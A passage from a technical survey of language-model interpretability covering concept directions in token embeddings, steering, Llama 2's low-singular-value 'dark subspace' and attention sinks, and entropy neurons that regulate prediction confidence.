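Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities, gender, capitalization, word frequency and four pairs of languages, with between 4 and 63 word pairs for each concept. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the remaining pairs and projected the held-out difference onto it, then did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 concepts, the real pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

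Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Most of the exceptions made sense, since verb forms overlapped with one another and so did language pairs. The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well in Llama 2, though under it word frequency overlapped with many concepts that should be separate from it. In Gemma 2B, the dot product failed but the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tied tables may be the reason, because tying makes the origin of the token vectors meaningful.

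The probing experiment used passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia and computed the dot product of each final state with the French–Spanish token direction. The sign of the dot product separated the two languages, while the gender direction did not separate them. This experiment gives the most evidence about the layers, because the direction comes from 35 word pairs and the states come from running text. It is still a fairly easy test, since a state used to predict a Spanish word should favour Spanish tokens.

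The steering experiment used 15 openings, such as "Long live the", for which the model's top prediction is "king". Adding the gender direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". Adding the capitalization direction raised "King" relative to "king" but didn't affect "queen" relative to "king". The French–Spanish direction changed neither. As more of the gender direction was added for "Long live the", "queen" became the top token and "king" eventually left the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest setting put "woman" first and "queen" second, since the gender direction favours female words generally.

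These steering results provide less evidence than one might expect from 15 openings, because the added vector goes straight into the unembedding, where it changes a pair's log-odds by the same amount in every context. The results confirm that the inner product separates gender from capitalization, but they don't test how the layers use either concept. The steered vector also generally lies outside the ellipsoid of states that the final normalization can produce.

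### Categories and hierarchies

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so it has no word pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give such a feature a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. In whitened coordinates, the vector ℓ_animal should have the same dot product with every animal word, so that adding it to a state promotes all animals equally. A category such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish becomes a polytope, a solid with one feature vector at each corner. For a hierarchy, they derive

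ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Moving a hidden state from animals to mammals shouldn't change how strongly it favours animals. "The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" estimates vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and finds the predicted geometry in Gemma and Llama 3.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique published on LessWrong, argues that whitening in many dimensions produces this geometry almost automatically. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call all three "bleggs" and call a alone a "lant". If a feature's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then ℓ_blegg has a squared length of 1/3, and its dot product with ℓ_lant is also 1/3. The hierarchy equation holds exactly, for categories that mean nothing. (The post uses the sum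 of the vectors, for which the equation fails, but the average repairs the example.)

In the critique, the original code produced the same near-right angles and polytopes when run on categories of about 100 random objects each. An untrained unembedding also produced them. The directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one would expect them to be opposite.

In reply, Park traced the problem to overlapping data, since every token used to estimate "mammal" also helps to estimate "animal". He split the data so the two estimates no longer shared tokens. In the made-up example, estimating "blegg" from b and c alone gives a squared length of 1/2 and a dot product of 0 with a, so the equation is off by 1/2. Shuffled token vectors failed Park's test in the same way, while Gemma's real ones still passed. This is good evidence that the token vectors encode hierarchy. The perpendicularity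 in the original plots was not good evidence of this, and the polytopes remain weak evidence because random points in high dimensions almost never fall inside one another's convex hull.

The geometry may also have a simpler origin than the theory proposes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts from co-occurrence statistics that the main directions of variation among words will separate broad categories first and finer ones later. This prediction fits both word2vec and large language models, and it doesn't require concepts to be exactly perpendicular.

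### Human ratings of words

Perpendicular concepts may not be desirable. When people rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, their ratings correlate across scales. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that three underlying dimensions capture much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looked for the same pattern in token vectors.

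Their human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people and covered 301 words on 28 scales. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged them. A word's score was the cosine between its vector and this average. In three sizes of Gemma 3, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

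The relations between scales matched more closely. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Kozlowski and colleagues correlated every scale with every other, once using human ratings and once using the model's scores. The two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82. Three components accounted for 40–55% of the variation in the model's scores, whereas three of 28 unrelated scales would account for about 11%. The components resembled the psychologists' dimensions, except that the second ran from plain and bland to colourful and spicy instead of from weak to strong. The result doesn't show that token meaning in general is three-dimensional, because about half the variation lay outside the three components and the study covered only 28 evaluative scales.

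Whitening the token vectors lowered the average match with human ratings by about 20%. Softness and kindness are separable because a word can have one without the other, but soft words tend to be kind words. The assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary seems to fail for scales like these. Whitening still helps to change one concept without disturbing others, but the original vectors better reflect how people associate concepts.

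Kozlowski and colleagues also moved individual words along one scale and measured the effect on the others. They added a vector 0.35 times as long as the word's own, rescaled the result to the original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". The side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales, reaching an average of about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model. The effects were smaller in larger models.

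Unlike the king and queen experiment, this one uses the whole network. It edits the input vector of "winter", while the score compares two answer words whose vectors stay fixed. The layers must therefore respond to the altered direction.

### Distances between predictions

The same change in the hidden state can affect the token probabilities by different amounts depending on where it starts, because softmax is nonlinear, but a fixed inner product gives that change the same length everywhere. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore measure the distance between two hidden states by the KL divergence between the token distributions they produce.

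Every state ĥ has a second description in this geometry, the average token vector weighted by the model's probabilities:

φ(ĥ) = Σ_t p_t w_t

The same average appeared in the gradient with respect to the hidden state. The midpoint of two hidden states gives a different prediction from the midpoint of their averages. Suppose the tokens "Paris", "Berlin" and "the" have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). One context gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19, and another swaps the probabilities of the two cities.

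| Halfway between | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two states | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| the two average token vectors | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.19 |

The midpoint of the states favours words that both contexts allow, while the midpoint of the averages also keeps words that only one allows. Park and colleagues found the same contrast in a language model and in a model that matches images with text. They describe the path between the averages as a mixture of the two distributions, which is exact in this example but not in general, as the square of king, queen, man and woman shows. There, a state that strongly favours "king" has an average near (1, 1), and one that strongly favours "woman" has an average near (−1, −1). The midpoint of these averages is near (0, 0), where all four words have a probability of about one quarter.

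The paper applies this to steering. Ordinary steering adds a probe's direction β to the state. Dual steering adds it to φ instead, which for a small step ε means solving

Cov_p(w) Δĥ = ε β

where Cov_p weights each token vector by its current probability. The causal inner product uses the same formula with every token weighted equally, so the two methods agree at a state where all tokens are equally likely and diverge as the prediction becomes more definite. When nearly all the probability is on a few tokens, Cov_p is almost singular, and the method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible.

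Park and colleagues prove that, among all states with a given value on the probe, dual steering finds the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original. This addresses a weakness in their earlier work. The log-odds between two words don't determine their total probability, so a vector can shift "mother" against "father" but also move probability from both words to "friend". In one test on Gemma 3 4B, they tried to change a sentence's next word from "maintain" or "operate" to "maintains" or "operates". Ordinary steering temporarily moved much of the probability to "to", while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. Dual steering also preserved unrelated probabilities better across the other concepts they tested.

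Dual steering is guaranteed to change unrelated concepts as little as possible only if the probe gives the right concept probability everywhere, even far from its training data. No real probe does this, but dual steering still did better in experiments that violated the condition. Park and colleagues steer only the vector that enters the softmax in their experiments and leave intermediate layers to future work.

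### Concepts the token vectors can miss

Word pairs exist only for concepts that single tokens can express. Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so even this common female title has no token vector of its own. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the hierarchy method can't handle the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, and looks for such relations in intermediate layers instead. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that truthfulness and sycophancy are even harder to handle because they are properties of whole answers. A model may represent all of these without a matching difference between token vectors, just as the template lens yielded usable directions for names of several tokens.

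A word pair can also stand for more than one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem, but it doesn't help with tokens that have several uses, such as the French word "est", which Llama 2 also uses to begin "estuary".

Some features affect the output only after further computation. For example, the vectors of the four words in the square could have a third entry of zero, while the third entry of an early hidden state is 1 when the text has mentioned Elizabeth. When that entry is 1, a later layer could add (0, −1, 0) to the state, which raises the logit of "queen" by 2 relative to that of "king". The third entry then affects the prediction, but the token vectors do not differ in that entry, so no one could find the feature by analyzing the unembedding alone.

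Finding a gender direction in the token vectors also doesn't establish that earlier layers use it. The model could store gender along a different direction in those layers and rotate it into place just before the output. The steering vectors that Lee and colleagues transferred between models suggest that the two directions are often related, but checking this for a particular concept requires measuring or changing hidden states at those layers.

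## Llama 2's use of directions the unembedding barely reads

A feature that only later layers use could lie along the unembedding's singular directions with the smallest singular values, where it would hardly change the logits. In 2024, Cancedda suspected that language models use these directions to keep information that matters for words far ahead but should not affect the prediction of the next one. The experiments on Llama 2 suggested instead that the model uses them to control attention. In October 2026, experiments on newer models partly supported the original guess.

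### Twenty bands

Cancedda multiplied the learned scale of Llama 2's final RMSNorm into the unembedding matrix, sorted the singular directions of the result from largest to smallest singular value, and split them into twenty equal bands. In Llama 2 13B, each band has 256 of the 5,120 directions. Cancedda calls the span of the band with the smallest singular values the dark subspace, after dark matter.

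Cancedda compared the weights with the singular directions and found that components differ widely in which directions they read from and write to. Some attention heads and feed-forward networks in the 70B model write heavily into the bottom band. This could just mean that layers put useless output where it does the least harm. If so, deleting the bottom band shouldn't make predictions worse.

If the columns of V_j are the directions in band j, then V_jV_jᵀh is the part of the state h that lies in that band. A filter that keeps the top k bands replaces h with

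h′ = V₁V₁ᵀh + V₂V₂ᵀh + … + V_kV_kᵀh

At k = 20 the filter changes nothing, and at k = 19 it deletes only the bottom band, so a sharp fall in the loss between 19 and 20 means that the model depends on that band. As a control, Cancedda removed the same number of random perpendicular directions. Each run applies the filter either to the output of one feed-forward network or to the whole residual stream after one layer. The loss is an average over 405 short English web passages, which total 13,268 tokens.

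Llama 2's input table has its own singular directions, so Cancedda also built a milder filter. It projects the state onto the lowest bands of one table and then the other, and deletes only what remains after both projections.

In the 13B model, filtering the feed-forward networks in layers 0 and 3 did far more damage than filtering any others. For the layer 3 network (the fourth of 40, since Cancedda numbers layers from zero), the loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through. The layer 0 network writes mostly into directions where the input table, not the unembedding, has small singular values, so we can infer little about the dark subspace from its importance. Layer 1 of the 7B model and layers 2 and 8 of the 70B model have networks like the one in layer 3 of the 13B model.

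Filtering the whole residual stream gave similar results. Even a light filter after layer 3 raised the loss considerably, and the milder filter did more harm than removing random directions until about layers 20 to 25. The bottom band therefore holds something the model uses.

### A huge vector at the first token

Every text given to Llama 2 begins with a special beginning-of-text token. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the hidden states at this first token are the same for every text. In the 13B model, the feed-forward network in layer 3 adds a very long vector there, almost entirely in the bottom band. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, where feed-forward networks and attention heads erase it and replace it with a vector that encodes the model's prediction for the first word. In the 70B model, the long vector forms in two steps,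 at layers 2 and 8.

Other researchers observed the same phenomenon in individual entries of hidden states. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries can be 100,000 times as large as others. In Llama 2 7B, these massive activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the 13B model, they occur only at the first token, according to *House of Cards* (2024). *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they appear within a single layer in both models but build up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT.

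If a vector in the bottom band consists almost entirely of two large entries, the token vectors must vary very little in those two coordinates after the learned scale multiplies them.

### Somewhere to send attention

Like the copy head in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, an attention head scores positions with a query and keys, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The head averages the positions' value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Because the weights add up to 1, the head must attend to something even when no position is relevant.

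Three ordinary tokens that each score 0 would, on their own, each get a third of the attention. If the first token of the text scores 5, it gets 98%, and if its value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. When one of the ordinary tokens is relevant and scores 8, that token gets 95%, and the head works as usual. Xiao and colleagues described this behaviour in 2023 and called a token that collects spare attention an attention sink.

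The long vector keeps the sink stable. Attention heads receive a state only after normalization, which rescales it to a fixed length. When one vector is much longer than everything else in the state, later additions barely change the normalized state, so the heads in successive layers get nearly the same input. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token gets high attention scores because its keys have a large cosine similarity with the queries, even though its keys and values are shorter than those of other tokens. The vector's length therefore doesn't raise the scores directly.

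Cancedda tested whether the attention sink explains the damage from deleting the bottom band. The test replaced the lower bands with the same bands from a different text, at the same layer and position, instead of deleting them. This leaves the first token's state intact, because that state is identical in every text, but gives all other states the wrong content. With this replacement, the sharp fall in loss between 19 and 20 bands disappeared. It was clearly visible again when Cancedda deleted bands only at the first token. Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace serves mainly to make the attention sink possible.

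Cancedda reports this test for the 13B model, which is well suited to it. In the 7B model, the first full stop also has massive activations, so a swap would put them in the wrong place.

### Deleting other bands

If the bottom band matters mainly for the sink, deleting other directions might do little harm as long as that band is kept. Cancedda therefore kept the top bands and the bottom band and deleted some of those between. Removing bands 15 to 19 (1,280 directions, a quarter of the total) after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. That increase is small for so many directions, but it raises perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5. Cancedda repeated the experiment on program code and on the 7B and 70B models.

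The difference is clearer in the text the model generates. The 13B model wrote coherent text when 10–20% of the directions were removed but the bottom band was kept, wherever the filter was applied. The milder filter, which removes dark content, often caused repetition. When it was applied after layer 1 and covered only the last 5% of directions, the model continued a news item about a New Zealand reptile with "a tuatara that is a tuatara that is a tuatara". Cancedda suggests that attention heads largely copy from earlier tokens, and copy too much when they can't attend to the sink.

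The filter can't have deleted the long vector in that example, because the vector doesn't exist yet after layer 1. Perhaps the layer 3 network needs some bottom-band input to produce it, or perhaps the early layers use the band for something else.

### Why the bottom band is a useful place

A vector that long would dominate the logits if it pointed along the token vectors. We can add a third dimension to the three-token vocabulary in which the tokens hardly differ, with cat at (1, 0, 0.01), dog at (0.8, 0.6, −0.01) and car at (0, 3, 0). Adding 20 along this dimension to the state (1, 0.5, 0) makes the state almost 18 times as long. Without normalization, this raises cat's logit by only 0.2, lowers dog's by 0.2 and doesn't change car's.

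RMSNorm changes this, because a long component makes it shrink the rest of the state. With a learned scale of 1, car's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.34, and all three tokens become about equally likely. (Entropy neurons, covered in the next section, use this effect to adjust a model's confidence.) Placing the vector in the bottom band keeps it from favouring particular tokens, but it would still flatten the prediction at its own position. Erasing it in the last layers would prevent this.

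Cancedda gives another reason for the location. A head that attends to the sink copies something from it to the current position, and this should interfere as little as possible with the next-token prediction there. The location alone doesn't guarantee this, because the head's own matrices can turn a bottom-band vector into any direction. The small value vectors reported in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* limit the interference more directly.

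Researchers still debate what sinks are good for. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across positions makes the states too similar. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also lists theories in which the sink acts as a fixed bias, because it adds nearly the same vector regardless of the text.

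A sink doesn't always need a huge vector. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations and sinks occur together largely because the input to each layer is normalized, and that without this normalization they no longer have to. Some newer models have a built-in sink parameter that can absorb spare attention, but in one of them, DeepSeek-V4, the first token can still receive a lot of attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026). Cancedda explains how Llama 2 builds its sink, but cautions that other models may build theirs differently or not need one.

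### A blind spot of the logit lens

The sink vector barely shows up in the logit lens. In the middle layers, it makes up almost the whole state at the first token, but the unembedding maps it to logits that differ very little. The lens still returns top tokens, as it does for any vector, but these tokens don't indicate the sink vector's role. Reading weights through the vocabulary, as Dar and colleagues do, has the same weakness, because a value vector in the bottom band also has top tokens.

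The lens can therefore miss part of a state because no word corresponds to it. The J-lens does better in principle, because it accounts for how later layers transform a state. But a sink doesn't make any particular word more likely, so a list of words describes it poorly. Sparse autoencoders don't rely on the vocabulary, and some of their features line up with these directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that about 0.4% of the features at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B read noticeably from the unembedding's last ten singular directions.

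Cancedda also found bottom-band content that the first token couldn't explain. Attention maps often show many later tokens attending to a few tokens other than the first. Cancedda selected such cases, about 3% of all combinations of token and layer, and measured the ratio of the length of each state's bottom-band part to the length of the rest. From about layer 13 onwards, this ratio grew considerably for the selected tokens, while the average over all tokens stayed below 0.75. The selected states had cosines near zero with the first token's state, so they did not contain the same vector. Cancedda writes that these results neither confirm nor rule out that the tokens are additional sinks.

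### Copying without the right bottom band

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, studied what the bottom band does at these other positions. They left the first token untouched in every experiment so that the sink would keep working. They used Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 4,096 dimensions and therefore 205 directions in the bottom band.

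Kuleshova and colleagues started with a pure copying task. Each of 128 sequences consisted of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. A model can't predict the first half, but it can predict the second almost perfectly by copying. Like Cancedda, they replaced the bottom-band part of each state with the corresponding part of the state at the same position in another sequence. They did this in four consecutive layers and rescaled each state to its original length.

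In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero when the four layers started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell less, but still more than in the control. Swapping only the last 64 or 128 directions also impaired copying in Qwen3-8B, and the damage grew with the number of directions.

As a control, Kuleshova and colleagues swapped a block of directions from the middle of the spectrum. They made the block just wide enough to raise the loss on Wikipedia text as much as the bottom-band swap did, to within 0.01 nats. For layers 8–11 and 20–23 of Qwen3-8B, this took only 205 directions, the same number as in the bottom band. These are the cleanest comparisons because the two swaps match in both the number of directions and the increase in loss. In these layers, only the bottom-band swap destroys copying.

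### Answers from the passage or from memory

A second set of tests used real questions. NQ-Swap and ConflictQA give the model a passage that contains a false answer. One passage names Gyanendra of Nepal as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee, while the model learned in training that it was Paul Hogan. Kuleshova and colleagues counted how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than its own. Three other tests, Cities, Sports and Celebrity, consist of yes-or-no questions without any passage, so the model has to rely on facts it learned in training.

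These texts differ in length, so the researchers couldn't swap states between them position by position. Instead, they shuffled the bottom-band parts among the positions of a single text in layers 20–23, again leaving out the first token. The table shows the share of examples in which the model preferred the target answer, which was the passage's answer in the first two tests and the true answer in the other three.

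| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Bottom band shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | Celebrity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
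| Llama 3.1 8B | Cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sports | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Celebrity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the bottom band mostly destroys the preference for the passage and barely affects stored facts. The yes-or-no questions are hard enough to reveal damage, since the control lowers those scores by 14 to 17 points. The effect on the passage's answer also appears in neighbouring layers. In layers 16–19, the NQ-Swap score falls to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.61 and 0.88 under the control.

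Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a third answer for each NQ-Swap question, a plausible name that was neither in the passage nor the model's remembered answer. Shuffling the bottom band made this name and the remembered answer more likely by almost the same amount. When the model loses the information from the passage, plausible answers in general seem to become more likely, not just the remembered one.

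Unlike the copying test, shuffling also moves any information about position to the wrong place. In the control for layers 20–23 of Qwen3-8B, 205 middle directions were enough to match the bottom-band swap between texts, but matching the shuffle took 2,648, almost two thirds of all directions. Part of the fall from 0.88 to 0.22 may therefore come from lost positional information. That loss can't fully explain the bottom band's role, since copying still collapsed in the copying test, which kept every part at its original position.

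In another experiment, Kuleshova and colleagues changed only the proportions of the bands within each hidden state. Strengthening the bottom band relative to the rest made both models choose the passage's answer more often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the benefit peaked at a change of about 20% and then declined. The researchers don't know how the bottom band affects the use of context, but they suspect that it carries signals that guide where attention heads attend.

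### Why Cancedda's swap showed no such role

Cancedda's swap and the copying test change the hidden states in almost the same way, but one had little effect and the other destroyed a basic ability.

The results differ largely because the researchers measured different things. Cancedda averaged the loss over ordinary web passages of about 33 tokens each, which contain little to copy. If the swap raised the loss by 3 nats on one token in fifty and didn't affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.06 nats, which is easy to overlook beside the damage from a broken sink. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that their swaps had little effect on ordinary text in most layers, so the measurements are compatible. Cancedda's data support the claim that the sink matters most for average loss, but they can't rule out a second role that appears only when the answer depends on earlier text.

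In the newer experiments, Kuleshova and colleagues also intervened more forcefully, swapping or shuffling bands in four consecutive layers. Cancedda swapped bands after one layer, so the next layer could write the correct content again.

Differences between the models may matter too. Kuleshova and colleagues found that the bottom band accounts for 77% of the final-layer state's length in Qwen3-8B and 58% in Llama 3.1 8B. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, measured squared length after normalization in the base models and found a wider gap, 69% against 24%. A random direction would have about 5% of its squared length in that band. If the middle layers differ in the same way, a swap changes more of the state in Qwen3-8B, which could explain why swaps harm Llama 3.1 8B less. They might harm Llama 2 even less,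 but Kuleshova and colleagues didn't test it.

The Dark Matter Ratio measures how much of a Llama 2 state lies in the bottom band. It is the length of the bottom-band part divided by the length of the whole state. DarkLens, a hallucination detector, treats a low ratio as a sign that an answer isn't based on the text the model was given. When answers to a question-answering test were ranked by the ratio alone, a hallucinated answer came out as more suspect than a faithful one about 72% of the time in both Llama 2 7B and 13B, where guessing would give 50%.

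For the 7B model, a ratio computed from middle directions did no better than guessing. Bottom-band content at ordinary positions is therefore associated with the use of context in the models Cancedda studied as well. This is only a correlation, and the researchers chose the layer and number of directions using validation data. Running the copying test on Llama 2 13B would show whether that model also needs this content to copy.

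## How directions with little effect on the logits still change the prediction

Kuleshova and colleagues changed the bottom band in the middle of the network, where later layers could still use its content. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain. A change to the bottom band at this point can still alter the prediction, either through the final normalization or directly through the unembedding, although the unembedding amplifies this band less than any other.

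### Neurons that lengthen the state

A feed-forward network adds each neuron's value vector to the residual stream, weighted by the neuron's activation m_i. In the last layer of GPT-2, a few neurons have unusually long value vectors that have almost no effect on the differences between logits. Katz and Belinkov noticed these neurons in 2023. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changes the entropy of the prediction more than raising other neurons' activations does. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over tokens, so it is low when the model is confident.

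Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so training should have shrunk these if the neurons did nothing. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the six entropy neurons they examined in GPT-2 small write almost entirely into the last dozen of the unembedding's 768 singular directions. The singular values drop almost to zero near the 755th direction, so the unembedding maps anything in the directions after the drop to nearly zero. The paper calls these directions an effective null space. This null space is smaller than the bottom band, which has 38 directions in this model.

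LayerNorm discards the mean of the state, which could account for one of these directions but not for a dozen. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout helps produce the rest. Dropout sets random entries to zero during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. The researchers compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the version trained with it had lower singular values. The difference was largest among roughly the ten smallest values.

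A vector in the effective null space can still make the prediction less confident by making the state longer. The sink vector would do this if the last layers didn't erase it. Suppose the final state has length 4 and, after normalization, gives token A a logit of 5 and token B a logit of 0. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 3 that is perpendicular to the state and to every token vector. By Pythagoras, the state now has length 5, so normalization shrinks the part that determines the logits to four fifths of what it was. A's logit falls to 4 and B's stays at 0. If these are the only two tokens, A's probability drops from 0.993 to 0.982.

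The small drop in confidence raises the loss by 0.011 nats if A comes next and lowers it by 0.99 nats, from 5.01 to 4.02, if B comes next. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss whenever A comes next less than about 98.9% of the time.

Shrinking every logit by the same factor doesn't change which token ranks first. In GPT-2, however, β adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and this amount doesn't shrink with the rest, so a common token could occasionally overtake the top one.

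### Holding the scale fixed

Stolfo and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's effect comes from changing the normalization's divisor. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average value on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the absolute change in loss twice, once with the normalization working as usual and once with its divisor held at the original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed a great deal for the entropy neurons, where in some cases only a small fraction of the effect was direct.

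About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect came through the scale in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in the Pythia and Gemma families, where much of the effect evidently arises in some other way.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small behaves much like the one in the example. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. For instance, after "Mes", GPT-2 confidently predicted "otherapy", which was not the next token, and the neuron reduced the loss.

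This neuron has its largest effect on repeated text, because GPT-2's predictions become very confident when it can copy. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average during the first, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary web text with a repeated six-token phrase, a similar restriction lowered entropy by up to 20%.

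The neuron seems to respond to repetition in general. Its average activation during the second copy was about 9, but fell to about 4 when the researchers forced one induction head in an earlier layer to attend only to the first token. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. That average contains no information about particular words, so most of what reaches the neuron must be a signal that the text is repeating.

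### GPT-2 without LayerNorm's division

Another test replaces each LayerNorm's varying divisor with a fixed number. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this to the released GPT-2 models one normalization at a time, fine-tuning in between so that the model could adapt. The modified GPT-2 medium had a loss of 2.764 on held-out web text, compared with 2.739 for a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

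The three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium kept their long value vectors after the change, and these vectors still pointed mostly into the effective null space. In the original model, replacing all three activations with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. The same replacement had no measurable effect on either in the modified model. This result partly follows from arithmetic, because once the divisor is fixed, a last-layer vector that the unembedding maps to zero cannot affect the output. The neurons' actual vectors meet that condition only approximately, but the test confirms that their remaining direct effect in GPT-2 is negligible.

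Fine-tuning alone also weakened these neurons in the control, perhaps because it slightly shrank the effective null space. Baroni and colleagues report that in GPT-2 XL, the largest model, ablating the top three neurons together moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

The modified models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034. The lost entropy neurons explain only part of this. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 small that kept LayerNorm lowered its entropy to the level of the modified model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

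Sparse autoencoders provide evidence that doesn't depend on picking out individual neurons. Few features in Gemma 2 2B read from the unembedding's last ten directions, but according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, three quarters of them are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and they make up 40% of all the features that are active that often. The tokens they promote are mostly under-trained ones, which don't help explain what the features do.

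Removing some of these features from the state changed the entropy of the prediction far more than removing random features did. Freezing the RMSNorm scale made this change much smaller for the feature with the largest effect, as the entropy-neuron account predicts. This feature is paired with one that points in the opposite direction, and the activation of the pair closely follows the model's entropy. Other features in the same directions hardly affected entropy. The researchers speculate that these track something else, such as the attention sink.

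### Every pair of tokens, or only the likely ones

Entropy neurons depend on the normalization to rescale the state. But in a 2026 preprint, Xu held the scale fixed and found that changes in the bottom band still had surprisingly large effects on the prediction.

The explanation depends on how one measures a change. Write Δ_t for the change in the logit of token t, after subtracting the average change over the vocabulary. The logit distance D is the sum of the squares of these numbers. The prediction change K is the KL divergence between the old and new token distributions. For small changes, both are sums over all pairs of tokens s and t:

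D = (1/V) Σ (Δ_s − Δ_t)²

2K ≈ Σ p_s p_t (Δ_s − Δ_t)²

The squared term is the same in both sums. It measures how far the log-odds between two tokens move. The logit distance gives every pair the same weight, while the prediction change weights each pair by the product of the two probabilities. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion pairs, almost all of which involve tokens that have no chance of coming next. They dominate D and contribute almost nothing to K. (Up to a constant, D is also the squared length of the change under the causal inner product, which counts every token equally too.)

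Xu illustrates the difference with the sentence "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely next words. Suppose each has a probability of one half. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 gives a logit distance of 0.5 and moves the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, a prediction change of 0.12. Making the same adjustment to two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million gives the same logit distance, but a prediction change hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

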